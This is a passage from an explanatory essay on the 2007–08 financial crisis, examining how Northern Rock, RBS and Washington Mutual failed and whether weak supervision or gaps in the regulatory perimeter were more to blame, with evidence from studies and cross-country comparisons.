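Adam Applegarth, Northern Rock's chief executive, told MPs that about half of the bank's wholesale borrowing was for less than a year. The bank also had to replace its mortgage securities regularly, because some fell due before borrowers had repaid the underlying mortgages. By the end of 2007 it had issued £71.7 billion of these securities and repaid about £24 billion, and it had to raise much of the repayment money by selling new ones. To save on costs, it sold them in a few large batches a year.

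### Why the capital requirement did not help

Northern Rock's official capital position improved just before it failed. On 29 June 2007 the FSA told the bank it could use its own risk models under Basel II, the revised international capital rules. Applegarth said this cut the risk weight on its home loans from 50% to 15%. As an illustration, the table applies both weights to all £86.8 billion of those loans, though the rules may have treated the securitized loans differently.

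| | 50% weight | 15% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | £43.4 billion | £13.0 billion |
| Capital required at 8% | £3.5 billion | £1.0 billion |

On 25 July the bank raised its interim dividend by 30.3%, saying it expected to have surplus capital for three or four years. It also announced plans to buy back shares, as The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reported. Its funding markets closed fifteen days later.

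The approval did not cause the failure, though it looks careless in hindsight. Northern Rock still met its capital requirement when it asked the Bank of England for help. The £2.4 billion difference in the table is about a tenth of its ordinary wholesale borrowing, so keeping all of it would not have made up for the lenders who left. Capital covers losses on loans, but Northern Rock's immediate problem was finding cash to repay debts as they fell due.

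More capital might have made some lenders willing to stay. In *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009), the economist Hyun Song Shin blamed high leverage combined with short-term borrowing from institutions, and argued that reliance on securitization was not an immediate factor. But when the Bank of England announced its support, it named the mortgage securitization market as one of the bank's difficulties. Separating old securities from new ones makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Investors who already held Northern Rock's mortgage securities could not demand early repayment, but the bank was counting on selling new ones to pay its other lenders.

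### Five weeks from market closure to depositor run

The day after markets froze on 9 August, the FSA contacted the firms it thought were at risk. Northern Rock replied on 13 August that it would be in difficulty if the freeze continued. It was due to sell another £5 billion of mortgage securities on 17 September, and *Shattered on the Rock?* (Milne and Wood, 2008) attributes the timing of its request for support to that planned sale.

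Northern Rock and the authorities spent the next month hoping that markets would reopen and looking for a buyer. One large retail bank was interested, but wanted to borrow about £30 billion from the Bank of England for two years without a penalty rate. Mervyn King, the governor, advised against the loan, partly because lawyers said it would count as state aid under European law. By 10 September the only option left was an emergency loan to Northern Rock itself.

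Officials planned to announce the loan on Monday 17 September, which would have given the bank a weekend to expand its website. Rumours on Thursday led them to move the announcement to Friday morning, but the BBC broke the news at 8.30 on Thursday evening. On Friday queues formed outside branches and the website crashed. Northern Rock had only 72 branches, many with two counters, and a large withdrawal could take 15 minutes, so a fairly small number of customers could cause long queues.

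Joining the queue was sensible because British deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full, and few customers could judge whether the bank would survive. According to the National Audit Office (2009), depositors withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days. That was about a fifth of the bank's retail deposits at the end of 2006. The run stopped after Alistair Darling, the finance minister, promised on Monday evening to guarantee all existing deposits. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

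### A liquidity test that lasted one week

Northern Rock was also subject to a liquidity rule, the Sterling Stock Regime, introduced in 1996. It required banks to hold enough easily sold assets to get through the first week of a crisis without new wholesale borrowing. This was meant to give the authorities time to arrange an orderly solution.

Suppose two banks each owe £20 billion to wholesale lenders and hold £1 billion of government bonds. Both must repay £1 billion this week. The first bank must then repay £1 billion every week, while the second has no further repayments due for five years. Both pass a test of whether they can cover one week's repayments, but if wholesale funding markets stay closed, the first defaults in the second week.

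The rule also ignored borrowing in foreign currencies and did not limit how much of a bank's funding could come from wholesale markets. Building societies did face such a limit, so Northern Rock could not have borrowed as it did if it had not converted from a building society to a bank in 1997. This resembles a gap in the regulatory perimeter, except that Northern Rock came under looser rules by becoming a bank.

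Northern Rock lasted five weeks after the markets closed, so the authorities had more time than the rule was designed to give them, but no good way to use it. Britain had no special procedure for failing banks, and King said that takeover law ruled out a sale over a weekend. According to UK Parliament, it was evident as early as 2004 that the Treasury was not ready for a bank failure. The authorities therefore lacked an important legal power, but it was a power over banks they already regulated.

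Northern Rock's own stress tests had a similar weakness. Its board had approved 20 scenarios, 15 of them involving liquidity, but none in which all its funding markets closed and stayed closed. In July 2007 the FSA told the bank it was unhappy with the scenarios and wanted more liquidity tests. Applegarth remembered the request as mainly about credit losses, such as those from a 40% fall in house prices.

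### How the FSA supervised Northern Rock

In early 2006 an FSA panel put Northern Rock under its lightest form of supervision and lengthened the interval between full reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Hector Sants, who became the FSA's chief executive in 2007, later told MPs that the FSA had considered trouble at the bank "a low probability" (BBC News, *FSA to 'learn lessons' from Rock*, 2007). He also said that three years between reviews was far too long (Accountancy Age, *FSA to consider Rock lessons*).

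The longer interval probably made little difference by itself, because a review two years after the panel's decision would have taken place in early 2008, several months after the run. The bigger problem was how little the FSA supervised the bank between reviews. The trade paper Money Marketing counted only one set of close supervisory meetings between February 2006 and August 2007, and the FSA had no triggers that would have made it reconsider how closely to watch the bank. Yet the bank's unusual funding was visible in its accounts, and in April 2007 the Bank of England publicly warned that banks' growing wholesale funding could become a risk if markets became less liquid.

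Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, at first denied that it had failed in its duties and said the effects of the credit crunch were "nearly impossible" to predict (*FSA under fire over Northern Rock*). MPs on the Treasury Committee disagreed in their *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008 as *The run on the Rock*. The report called Northern Rock's directors the "principal authors" of the bank's difficulties and described their business model as reckless. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to keep the bank from endangering the financial system.

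Two months later the Financial Services Authority published a summary of its own internal audit, which identified four failings:

- Supervisors did not press the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed.
- The supervisors' own managers did not adequately check the quality and rigour of their work.
- Too few people supervised the bank directly.
- The FSA did not make sure that supervisors used all the information it had about risks.

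Sants acknowledged that the supervision had been unacceptable, but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his doubt was reasonable for the last few months, because by the summer of 2007 there was little time to replace billions of pounds of short-term debt.

A supervisor who objected in early 2006 would have had much better options, such as making Northern Rock grow more slowly, borrow for longer or pay other banks for guaranteed credit lines. The American mortgage lender Countrywide had paid for such lines and drew $11.5 billion from them in August 2007. Northern Rock had much less of this protection. Credit lines might only have delayed Northern Rock's failure, since Countrywide still agreed to sell itself to Bank of America in January 2008. But a delay could have allowed an orderly sale before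 depositors panicked.

### RBS had the same weakness on a much larger scale

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), with about sixteen times Northern Rock's assets, also became unable to fund itself. It began to rely on emergency loans from the Bank of England on 7 October 2008, and the government eventually put in £45.5 billion of capital. Seven months earlier, the FSA's auditors had made Northern Rock look like an exception by describing its supervision as being at the "extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms they reviewed.

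The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) gives six main factors:

1. RBS had too little capital that could really absorb losses.
2. It relied too heavily on short-term wholesale funding.
3. Investors doubted the quality of its assets after years of rapid growth.
4. It lost large sums trading credit securities.
5. It led the 2007 takeover of ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, after inadequate checks.
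6. Confidence in the whole banking system collapsed in autumn 2008, and the weakest banks suffered most.

The FSA added poor management, governance and culture as a seventh factor.

Like Northern Rock, RBS met its capital requirement. At the end of 2007 its total capital was 11.2% of risk-weighted assets, against a minimum of 8%. The FSA recalculated RBS's strongest form of capital using the stricter definitions that regulators agreed after the crisis, and got about 2%. RBS had an estimated £470 billion of trading assets, but the low risk weights on them implied only about £2.3 billion of core capital. In 2008 RBS lost £12.2 billion on credit trading alone.

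RBS reported a loss of £40.7 billion for 2008, but most of it came from writing down the value of past acquisitions. Only £8.1 billion reduced its regulatory capital, less than the £12 billion it had raised from shareholders that June. The immediate cause of its failure was that lenders stopped renewing their loans, partly because they had doubts about its capital.

RBS depended more on overnight borrowing than its main British competitors did, and most of its very short-term funding gap was in foreign currencies, chiefly dollars. The Sterling Stock Regime did not cover foreign-currency debts. The FSA estimated that in August 2008 RBS would have needed either £125 billion to £166 billion more in easily sold assets or less short-term borrowing to meet the liquidity standard that regulators later designed.

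The takeover of ABN AMRO added to RBS's funding risk. RBS paid €22.6 billion in cash, more than half of it borrowed for a year or less. The deal also helped to quadruple RBS's guarantees to its own conduits by the end of 2007. ABN AMRO had given RBS "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information about its business. RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the purchase, although the FSA later thought it could arguably have stopped the deal by other means. In autumn 2007 the FSA concluded that RBS would run short of cash only in an extreme scenario, which it considered very unlikely.

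### Who was to blame

The FSA held RBS's managers and board ultimately responsible for their decisions. It also blamed "severely deficient" international capital rules and, to a lesser extent, its own supervision. It found that Northern Rock's supervisors had fallen short of its normal practice, while those at RBS had largely done what their superiors expected but had followed an approach that was itself wrong. That approach involved little analysis of the bank's assets, gave liquidity a low priority and relied too much on assurances from management. The team supervising RBS grew from six people in August 2007 to 23 by 2011.

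The FSA was judging itself in this report, though Adair Turner, who oversaw it, had become chairman only weeks before RBS failed, and two outside advisers scrutinised the work. The report's emphasis on international rules is more convincing for capital than for liquidity. No international liquidity standard existed, and the Sterling Stock Regime was a British rule whose deficiencies the FSA had recognised in a 2003 discussion paper. In April 2004 the FSA decided not to consult on changes, partly because it was prioritising capital reform. The Treasury Committee's later inquiry, *Banking Crisis*, suggested that the international capital rules had arguably made matters worse by distracting leading experts.

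The FSA already regulated both banks. At Northern Rock, the liquidity rule was weak, and supervisors had reason to worry but did not follow it up. RBS was more clearly a failure of the rules, including one that the FSA could have begun to change on its own, and of a supervisory approach that left staff poorly equipped to notice what the rules missed.

Supporters of the perimeter explanation can reply that Northern Rock's trouble began in the market for mortgage securities, much of which was outside bank rules. The bank ran out of money after that market closed. Better regulation of American mortgage lenders and conduits might have kept that market open, and Northern Rock might then have survived.

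That is a good argument for dealing with the source of the shock, but it does not explain why Northern Rock was so exposed to it. Other large British banks relied much more on deposits and did not need emergency loans that September. The lenders who abandoned RBS included other banks, which were already regulated, and large companies that no plausible extension of bank regulation would cover. A supervisor could have asked Northern Rock how it would repay its lenders if it could not sell new securities, even without foreseeing trouble in American mortgages. Darling told MPs that the FSA should have asked the bank for its fallback position and acted on learning that it had none.

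## Why supervisors with the power to act did not

If the FSA had asked Northern Rock for its fallback position, it would still have needed to judge the answer and make the bank act on it. Supervision reduces a risk only when officials get through five steps:

1. They obtain the information.
2. They recognise the risk.
3. They have the legal power to act.
4. They decide to use it.
5. They make the firm comply.

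Suppose officials succeed at each of the five steps 80% of the time, and the steps do not affect one another. They fix about a third of the problems (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If they instead succeed 95% of the time at four of the steps but decide to act only 20% of the time, they fix 16%. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that to 20%, while deciding to act 60% of the time would raise it to 49%. In practice the steps do affect one another, because an examiner who expects no support may stop looking. But if officials mostly fail at deciding to act, giving them more firms to supervise or more powers will achieve little.

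*The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain, Viñals, Fiechter and colleagues, 2010), an International Monetary Fund paper, similarly distinguishes the ability to act from the will to act. According to an IMF (2010) article on the paper, ability depends on legal authority, resources, a clear strategy and good relations with other agencies, while will depends on a clear mandate, independence, accountability, skilled staff and some distance from the industry. The paper offers a framework and does not test which of these conditions matters most.

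### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle savings bank, had $307 billion of assets when it failed, the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also oversaw AIG. In 2005 WaMu's managers shifted from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards riskier loans. The next year they estimated that selling a subprime loan earned more than seven times as much as selling a fixed-rate one.

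*Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, 2010) gives the supervisor's examination hours, findings and ratings. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5, and a 2 means "fundamentally sound". The hours, unlike the findings, include examinations of legal compliance and computer systems.

| Examination | Hours | Findings | Findings graded as "criticisms" | Overall rating |
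|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 25 | 2 |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 11 | 2 |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 16 | 3 from February, 4 from September |

Between 2003 and 2007 the hours rose by 77%, while the number of criticisms, the most serious grade, fell from 25 to one. The loans got riskier over the same period.

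The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) counted more than 500 serious deficiencies from 2004 to 2008. The inspectors' figures give 397 findings for those years, of which the Office of Thrift Supervision graded only 42 as criticisms. The inspectors left out some findings, which may explain part of the gap. The agency may also have graded too mildly, since a WaMu official persuaded it in May 2006 to reduce a criticism to a "recommendation".

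WaMu is an example of a breakdown at every step. In 2005 its investigators found false information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one California office and 58% of those from another. They told senior executives, but nobody told the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the lending continued. The agency learned of the investigation only after a mortgage insurer refused in 2007 to cover one loan officer's loans.

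The risk was harder to recognise then than it looks now, partly because of how WaMu's main product worked. An option adjustable-rate mortgage let the borrower pay less than the interest due and add the rest to the debt. For example, a borrower who owes $300,000 at 7% is charged $1,750 in interest in the first month. If the borrower pays only $1,000 a month, the debt grows by $750 in the first month and reaches $330,000 after about three years. WaMu recalculated the payment once the debt had grown by 10%, or after five years at the latest, and it expected payments to rise by 60% on average. A loan made in 2005 could therefore look healthy until 2008, even if the borrower had never been able to afford it. WaMu also counted the unpaid interest as income, including $1.42 billion in its 2007 accounts.

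The Office of Thrift Supervision also had a gap in its legal power. It had no direct authority over Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender, because WaMu's parent company owned the lender separately from the bank. The state of Washington and the FDIC regulated Long Beach instead. In early 2006 WaMu asked to move Long Beach into the bank, which gave the agency both direct authority and a chance to set terms. The examiner in charge wrote that "we have to rely on our relationship" with WaMu to get the lending standards fixed. The agency approved the move with conditions, but later that year Long Beach had another wave of loans that defaulted almost immediately. The move in effect slightly extended the agency's supervisory perimeter but changed little.

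Supervision broke down most clearly at the decision to act. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that officials at the agency had not discussed enforcement against WaMu among themselves before 2008. This finding cannot be true of every subject, because in October 2007 the agency ordered the bank to fix its controls on money laundering. That order also shows that the agency had the power to act and knew how to use it. On lending, the examiner in charge wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" while the bank was not losing much money. But under the agency's own handbook, examiners were not supposed to accept profits as an excuse for risky loans.

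The last difficulty was getting WaMu to comply. In October 2006 the federal banking agencies issued guidance telling banks to check that borrowers could afford the full payment on loans like WaMu's. WaMu calculated that complying could cut its option mortgage lending by a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until someone forced the bank to act. According to WaMu's notes of a meeting, agency officials pointed out that the guidance mostly said "should", not "must". A review the next year found that the bank was not complying but did not recommend any action to correct this. The agency also relied on WaMu's own computer system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems examiners found.

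Two informal measures followed in 2008. A board resolution in March dealt only with WaMu's immediate need for cash. A broader agreement, which the agency's deputy director called a "benign supervisory document", came 18 days before the bank closed.

John Reich, who had run the agency, told senators that a run by depositors, not his agency's supervision, destroyed WaMu (the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*). Customers did withdraw $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman failed. WaMu also counted as well capitalised until the end, so the 1991 law requiring supervisors to act when capital runs low never applied. But the bank had lost more than $5 billion in the three quarters before the run, and examiners had been describing its weak lending standards since at least 2003. Despite years of examination, WaMu was not noticeably more careful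 than New Century, a large subprime lender with no bank supervisor. WaMu took borrowers' word for their income on half of its subprime loans, and New Century did so on more than 40% of its loans.

WaMu was unusually large, but the pattern was common. The Treasury Office of Inspector General (2010) completed 18 reviews of failed institutions and found that the Office of Thrift Supervision and the OCC frequently saw early warning signs but did not do enough about them in time. Like the FDIC's reviews, these cover only failed institutions.

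### Four explanations for not acting

Some economists blame supervisors' incentives. Edward Kane, who studied the savings-bank failures of the 1980s, argued that officials who close a bank are blamed at once, but if they wait, they may have moved on before the losses appear. Barth, Caprio and Levine also blame officials' incentives more than any lack of power. In the stronger form of this argument, called capture, supervisors come to serve the industry they oversee.

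Others think supervisors shared the market's false beliefs about risk, that agencies competed to attract banks, or that politicians supported the boom and would have punished anyone who interrupted it. These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Incentives and capture | Officials see the risk and hold back, especially where the agency depends on the firm |
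| Shared false beliefs | Officials with no stake in the firm are equally relaxed |
| Competition between agencies | Supervisors are softer on firms that can move to another agency |
| Political support for the boom | Supervisors are softer where elected officials want the lending to continue |

Some evidence from WaMu supports incentives as an explanation. The bank supplied 12 to 15% of the fees that funded the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency's director, John Reich, called WaMu "my largest constituent" in an email, though he later said the word was a habit from working in Congress. In July 2008 he told WaMu's chief executive that he would have preferred a milder measure than the agreement he was about to require.

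The FDIC had the opposite incentive, because its insurance fund held about $45 billion and might have been exhausted if WaMu had failed without a buyer. Yet it too accepted the rating of 2 until 2008. Its inspector general explained that the risks had not yet shown up as losses, although the FDIC's own analysts had warned of losses if house prices fell widely. Fees cannot explain the FDIC's acceptance of the rating. A better explanation is that both agencies habitually treated profit as a sign of safety.

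On 1 August 2008 the FDIC said that WaMu's rating should fall to 4, but the Office of Thrift Supervision resisted until 18 September, a week before it closed the bank. Since both agencies could already see the losses, incentives are a more likely reason for the delay than false beliefs.

The FDIC also had trouble getting information. Under an interagency agreement, it had to show that WaMu was a high risk before its examiners could get fuller access, but it needed that access to find out how high the risk was. In April 2007 it asked to check WaMu's loan files against the new mortgage guidance, and the Office of Thrift Supervision refused.

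Supervisors can defer to banks even when they don't depend on them for fees. The New York Fed did not depend on such fees, but its president, William Dudley, was worried enough about its methods to hire David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review them in 2009. Beim described examiners who deferred to banks and looked for consensus among themselves before raising a problem. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* quotes him as calling the New York Fed "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks". He found that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down". His report is good evidence about the New York Fed's culture, but it does not show which decisions would have been different under another culture.

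A culture like this makes it hard to tell capture from false belief. An examiner at one of the agencies overseeing WaMu said that colleagues had called him "the housing 'bubble' boy" for his gloomy predictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*. If examiners who doubt the boom learn to keep quiet, everyone at an agency can seem to believe the same thing.

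Competition between agencies probably made matters worse in America. Countrywide gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had argued for looser mortgage guidance than other agencies wanted. But competition was not necessary for this kind of failure, because the British and Swiss supervisors also failed to act and had no domestic rivals.

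The evidence that politics held supervisors back is weaker. A former WaMu risk officer told senators that either tolerance or political influence seemed to be holding back the agencies' leaders, but he was guessing. Better evidence would be records of elected officials intervening over particular banks, or a pattern of supervisors being more lenient where local politicians had more to lose. Elliott and colleagues took the problem seriously, arguing that "society must stand with supervisors" when they say no during a boom.

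The mix of causes seems to have varied from bank to bank. Examiners and managers at Citigroup mistakenly considered its super-senior slices safe, which was probably the main reason supervisors did not act on them. At WaMu, examiners had described the bad lending in detail, so a better explanation is that their superiors were unwilling to confront a profitable bank.

### Does closer supervision reduce risk?

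Case studies of failures cannot show whether supervision usually works. Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less cannot show it either, because supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so their attention would seem to have caused the trouble. Researchers have found three ways to avoid this problem.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared federal and state examiners, who take turns at many American banks. The law fixes the rotation, so neither the bank nor the examiners choose who comes next. If a bank's rating falls whenever federal examiners visit and recovers when state examiners return, the cause is unlikely to be a change in the bank. According to the published version, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading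 more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners.

The more lenient a bank's state examiners were compared with the federal ones, the more likely the bank was to get into severe distress later. This suggests that the federal examiners were finding real problems rather than just making more mistakes.

The study also helps test the competing explanations. Both sets of examiners applied the same rules to the same banks, so a false belief that everyone shared cannot explain the difference between them. In the 2012 version, Agarwal and colleagues thought capture could explain part of it. By 2013, they had found no support for one form of capture, in which examiners go easy on banks that might later employ them. They attributed the difference to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. Concern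 for the local economy is close to the political explanation, even if no politician intervenes.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a federal district where supervision of savings banks almost disappeared after the supervising office moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in the early 1980s. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department quit instead of moving, and most of the 11 who remained were junior administrators. Two field agents were left to cover almost 500 savings banks across 550,000 square miles. Rehiring was slow, and in 1986 Washington sent in 250 staff from other districts for a six-week round of examinations.

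The move had nothing to do with the condition of the savings banks, so it comes close to an experiment. With fewer examiners, the banks made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close banks that were already insolvent. The 1986 collapse in the oil price also damaged the Texas economy, so the effect of having fewer examiners is harder to isolate for failures than for the banks' own choices, such as how fast to grow.

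The third study examined smaller differences in supervisory attention. Each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks supervises the bank holding companies in its own district and tends to concentrate on the largest. A company of a given size may therefore rank in the top five in one district but much lower in another. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), reported that the top five received 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than companies of similar size in other districts.

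Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched these companies with similar ones outside the top five. The companies that received more supervisory attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and were less sensitive to industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. If these findings are right, closer supervision hurts banks' growth and profits less than they often claim. However, being among the largest companies in a region might affect a bank in ways that matching on size and business does not capture.

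Federal Reserve researchers wrote or co-wrote all three studies, and the Federal Reserve has an interest in finding that supervision works. Still, the studies' designs are much better than anything the crisis cases alone can offer. Together, the studies make it hard to argue that supervision is useless. They also support the view that 2008 was more a failure of supervision than of how many firms the rules covered, because the banks in each study were already regulated and the intensity or strictness of supervision still made a difference.

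### From single banks to a system-wide crisis

These results apply less clearly to a crisis like 2008. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study of rotating examiners covered banks with less than $10 billion of assets. WaMu was thirty times that size. The Little Rock case involved the loss of nearly all supervision, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a few examiners to the fifty or so already at Citibank.

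Supervision can also prevent failures at individual banks without making a system-wide crisis less likely. Suppose every bank has a 2% chance each year of failing through its own mistakes, and a 1% chance of failing in a shock that hits all banks together. If better supervision halves the first risk and doesn't change the second, each bank's total risk falls from about 3% to 2%. Researchers studying individual banks would correctly conclude that supervision had prevented a third of failures, even though the chance of a system-wide crisis was still 1%.

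Supervision could reduce the second figure too. The best evidence that it does is Hirtle and colleagues' finding that closely watched companies suffered less in downturns. But comparing banks with each other cannot reveal a mistake that all examiners make, such as trusting credit ratings.

A supervisor can also make one bank safer by letting it pass its risks to others. From 2000 to 2007 WaMu turned about $77 billion of subprime loans and $115 billion of option mortgages into securities. Examiners looked less closely at loans that WaMu meant to sell, because they would soon be off its books. After the bank failed, one official at the Office of Thrift Supervision wrote, "We were satisfied that the loans were originated for sale," and blamed the SEC and the Federal Reserve for what happened to them next.

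## What comparisons across firms and countries show

WaMu and other lenders sold many of their riskiest mortgages, so other firms bore much of the loss. This would seem to support the perimeter explanation if those firms were mostly outside bank regulation, and the supervision explanation if they were mostly supervised banks.

### Who held the losses

In February 2008, Greenlaw, Hatzius and colleagues estimated in *Leveraged Losses* that losses on American mortgages would total about $400 billion. They expected half of these losses to fall on leveraged American institutions, meaning firms that fund most of their assets by borrowing. They reached similar totals by projecting past default patterns, by using market prices for insurance on subprime securities, and by studying earlier housing busts in California, Massachusetts and Texas. They divided up the losses according to who held the mortgages,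 including the subprime ones.

| Holder | Subprime exposure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $319 billion | 23% |
| Hedge funds | $291 billion | 21% |
| American commercial banks | $250 billion | 18% |
| Foreign banks | $167 billion | 12% |
| Government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae | $112 billion | 8% |
| Finance companies | $95 billion | 7% |
| American investment banks | $75 billion | 5% |
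| Mutual and pension funds | $57 billion | 4% |

Commercial and foreign banks held 30% of the total, and investment banks, hedge funds and finance companies held about 34%. This rough balance depends on how Household Finance, a subprime lender owned by the British bank HSBC, is classified. Its $95 billion of loans are counted under American commercial banks, and moving them to finance companies changes the split to 24% and 41%. The figures also leave out credit default swaps, and therefore most of the exposure that caused AIG's collapse.

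As the crisis spread, estimates of losses grew. In late 2008, Hatzius's *Beyond Leveraged Losses* put mortgage losses at $750 billion if house prices fell another 15%. The IMF's *Estimates of Financial Sector Potential Writedowns (2007–10) by Geographic Origin of Assets* (2009) estimated write-downs of $4.05 trillion on loans and securities of all kinds from America, Europe and Japan. Banks accounted for 61% of that, insurers for 7%, and all other holders for 32%. The banks' share probably includes some losses of the former investment banks. A year later, according to the Press Herald, the IMF put banks' write-downs at $2.28 trillion, with 39% at American banks and 49% at banks in Britain and the euro area.

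Supervised banks therefore took the largest share of the losses, but this doesn't show they caused the panic. Banks make most loans in many countries, so they lose heavily in any deep recession. American home mortgages and the securities backed by them made up only about 35% of the IMF's total. Much of the rest came from company loans, credit cards and commercial property, and many of those loans went bad because of the recession that followed the panic.

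Losses can also fall on firms other than the ones investors ran on. Investors ran on conduits, but the guarantees passed the losses to banks. The Reserve Primary Fund's Lehman debt equaled about 0.02% of the IMF's total, yet it set off a run on similar funds. Mishkin (2008), in *On "Leveraged Losses"*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, said that a small loss at bond insurers could likewise have large and unpredictable effects. He also thought that other lenders could have replaced some of the banks' lending if the market for new securities had not closed at the same time.

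The counts are more useful for explaining why the damage was so large. Bernanke noted that stock markets can lose as much in a day as was lost on the mortgages. But leveraged firms owned less than 1.3% of American shares, compared with about half of American mortgages. Greenlaw and colleagues estimated that $200 billion of losses at such firms would make them shrink their balance sheets by nearly $2 trillion. This effect depends on how much a firm has borrowed, and is much the same for a commercial bank and an investment bank.

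### Large banks that did well and badly

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, studied why some large banks' shares performed better than others' between July 2007 and December 2008. Their main sample was 164 banks with more than $50 billion of assets each, from 32 countries, according to strategy+business' *The Limits of Good Governance in the Great Recession*. Banks with less leverage and less short-term market funding did better. Differences in national regulation were mostly unrelated to performance, except that banks did better in countries with more restrictions on activities such as securities trading, insurance and property investment.

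An earlier version, Beltratti and Stulz's *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (2009), gives more detail on a smaller sample of 98 banks in 20 countries.

| Average | Worst-performing quarter of banks | Best-performing quarter of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | −87% | −17% |
| Share return in 2006 | 33% | 8% |
| Deposits as a share of assets, end of 2006 | 53% | 73% |

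Every bank in this sample met the international minimum for its strongest form of capital at the end of 2006, although one had equity of only 1.85% of its total assets. Meeting the minimum therefore did not distinguish the banks that did well from those that did badly, but holding more capital than required did help. The banks that did worst had also been especially popular with stock market investors in 2006, so a supervisor who restrained them that year would have been disagreeing with investors as well as managers.

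In the same version, measures of national regulation explained about 9% of the variation in returns. A bank's home country alone explained 19%, and adding the bank's own characteristics raised that to 52%.

These results are weak evidence about the perimeter, because every firm in the sample was a deposit-taking bank. They are more relevant to supervision, but the indices measure only the powers officials had on paper. *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) notes that active and passive regulators with the same powers may have affected banks very differently. If most supervisors were not using their powers, we would expect those powers to make little difference, which is roughly what the study found, though other explanations would also fit.

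Share prices are also an imperfect measure of safety. In the 2009 version, banks with more powerful supervisors had worse returns. Data on 41 banks suggested that this was because those supervisors made banks raise more capital for a given amount of losses, which is costly for shareholders but makes the bank safer. That version also found that stricter oversight of capital helped, but this result did not hold in the published study.

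Ouarda Merrouche and Erlend Nier studied the years before the crisis and reached a different conclusion about official powers. Their 2011 study, which they described on VoxEU, compared OECD countries, most of them rich, from 1999 to 2007. Their main measure was the ratio of bank lending to core deposits, which rises as banks rely more on wholesale funding. It rose most in countries with large inflows of foreign capital, but strong supervisory powers reduced the effect of those inflows. *Bank regulation and supervision in the context of the global crisis* (Cihak, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2013) used a survey of 143 countries and found that supervisors in countries that had crises were less able to make banks adjust their capital or their reserves against losses. This comparison is weaker evidence because countries that had crises differed from the others in many ways besides their rules.

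The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Strong supervisory powers might have slowed the growth of wholesale funding without protecting shareholders once the crisis came. Either way, there is better evidence that capital and stable funding offer protection than that a supervisor's formal powers do.

### Canada and Spain

Four of Canada's five biggest banks made a profit in 2008, and all five did in 2009. None needed an explicit taxpayer bailout. Boone and Johnson accepted this in *The Canadian Banking Fallacy*, but they objected to using Canada as an argument for very large banks. The C.D. Howe Institute (2024), a Canadian think tank, reported that Canada had gone nearly 30 years without a significant bank failure.

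Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2011), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, attributed Canada's stability to the structure of its financial system. A few large Canadian banks had absorbed mortgage lending and investment banking, and one regulator oversaw them all. In the United States, a fragmented banking system had encouraged the growth of investment banks and money market funds, with several agencies competing to regulate them. Canada is probably the best evidence from any country for a wide regulatory perimeter. But Britain and Switzerland also each had a single agency overseeing banks that combined these businesses, and RBS and UBS still needed government rescues.

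Huang and Ratnovski's *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009) gave more weight to funding. Canadian banks relied more on deposits, and the share of deposits also predicted performance among the 72 largest commercial banks in OECD countries. By contrast, Canadian banks' capital and liquidity ratios were not exceptionally strong before the crisis, according to a passage quoted in Investing Daily's *On Deposits*. Huang and Ratnovski also credited Canadian rules and market structure with discouraging excessive risk.

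The two accounts overlap because mortgages that stay inside deposit-taking banks are more likely to be funded by deposits, though Northern Rock shows that they are not always.

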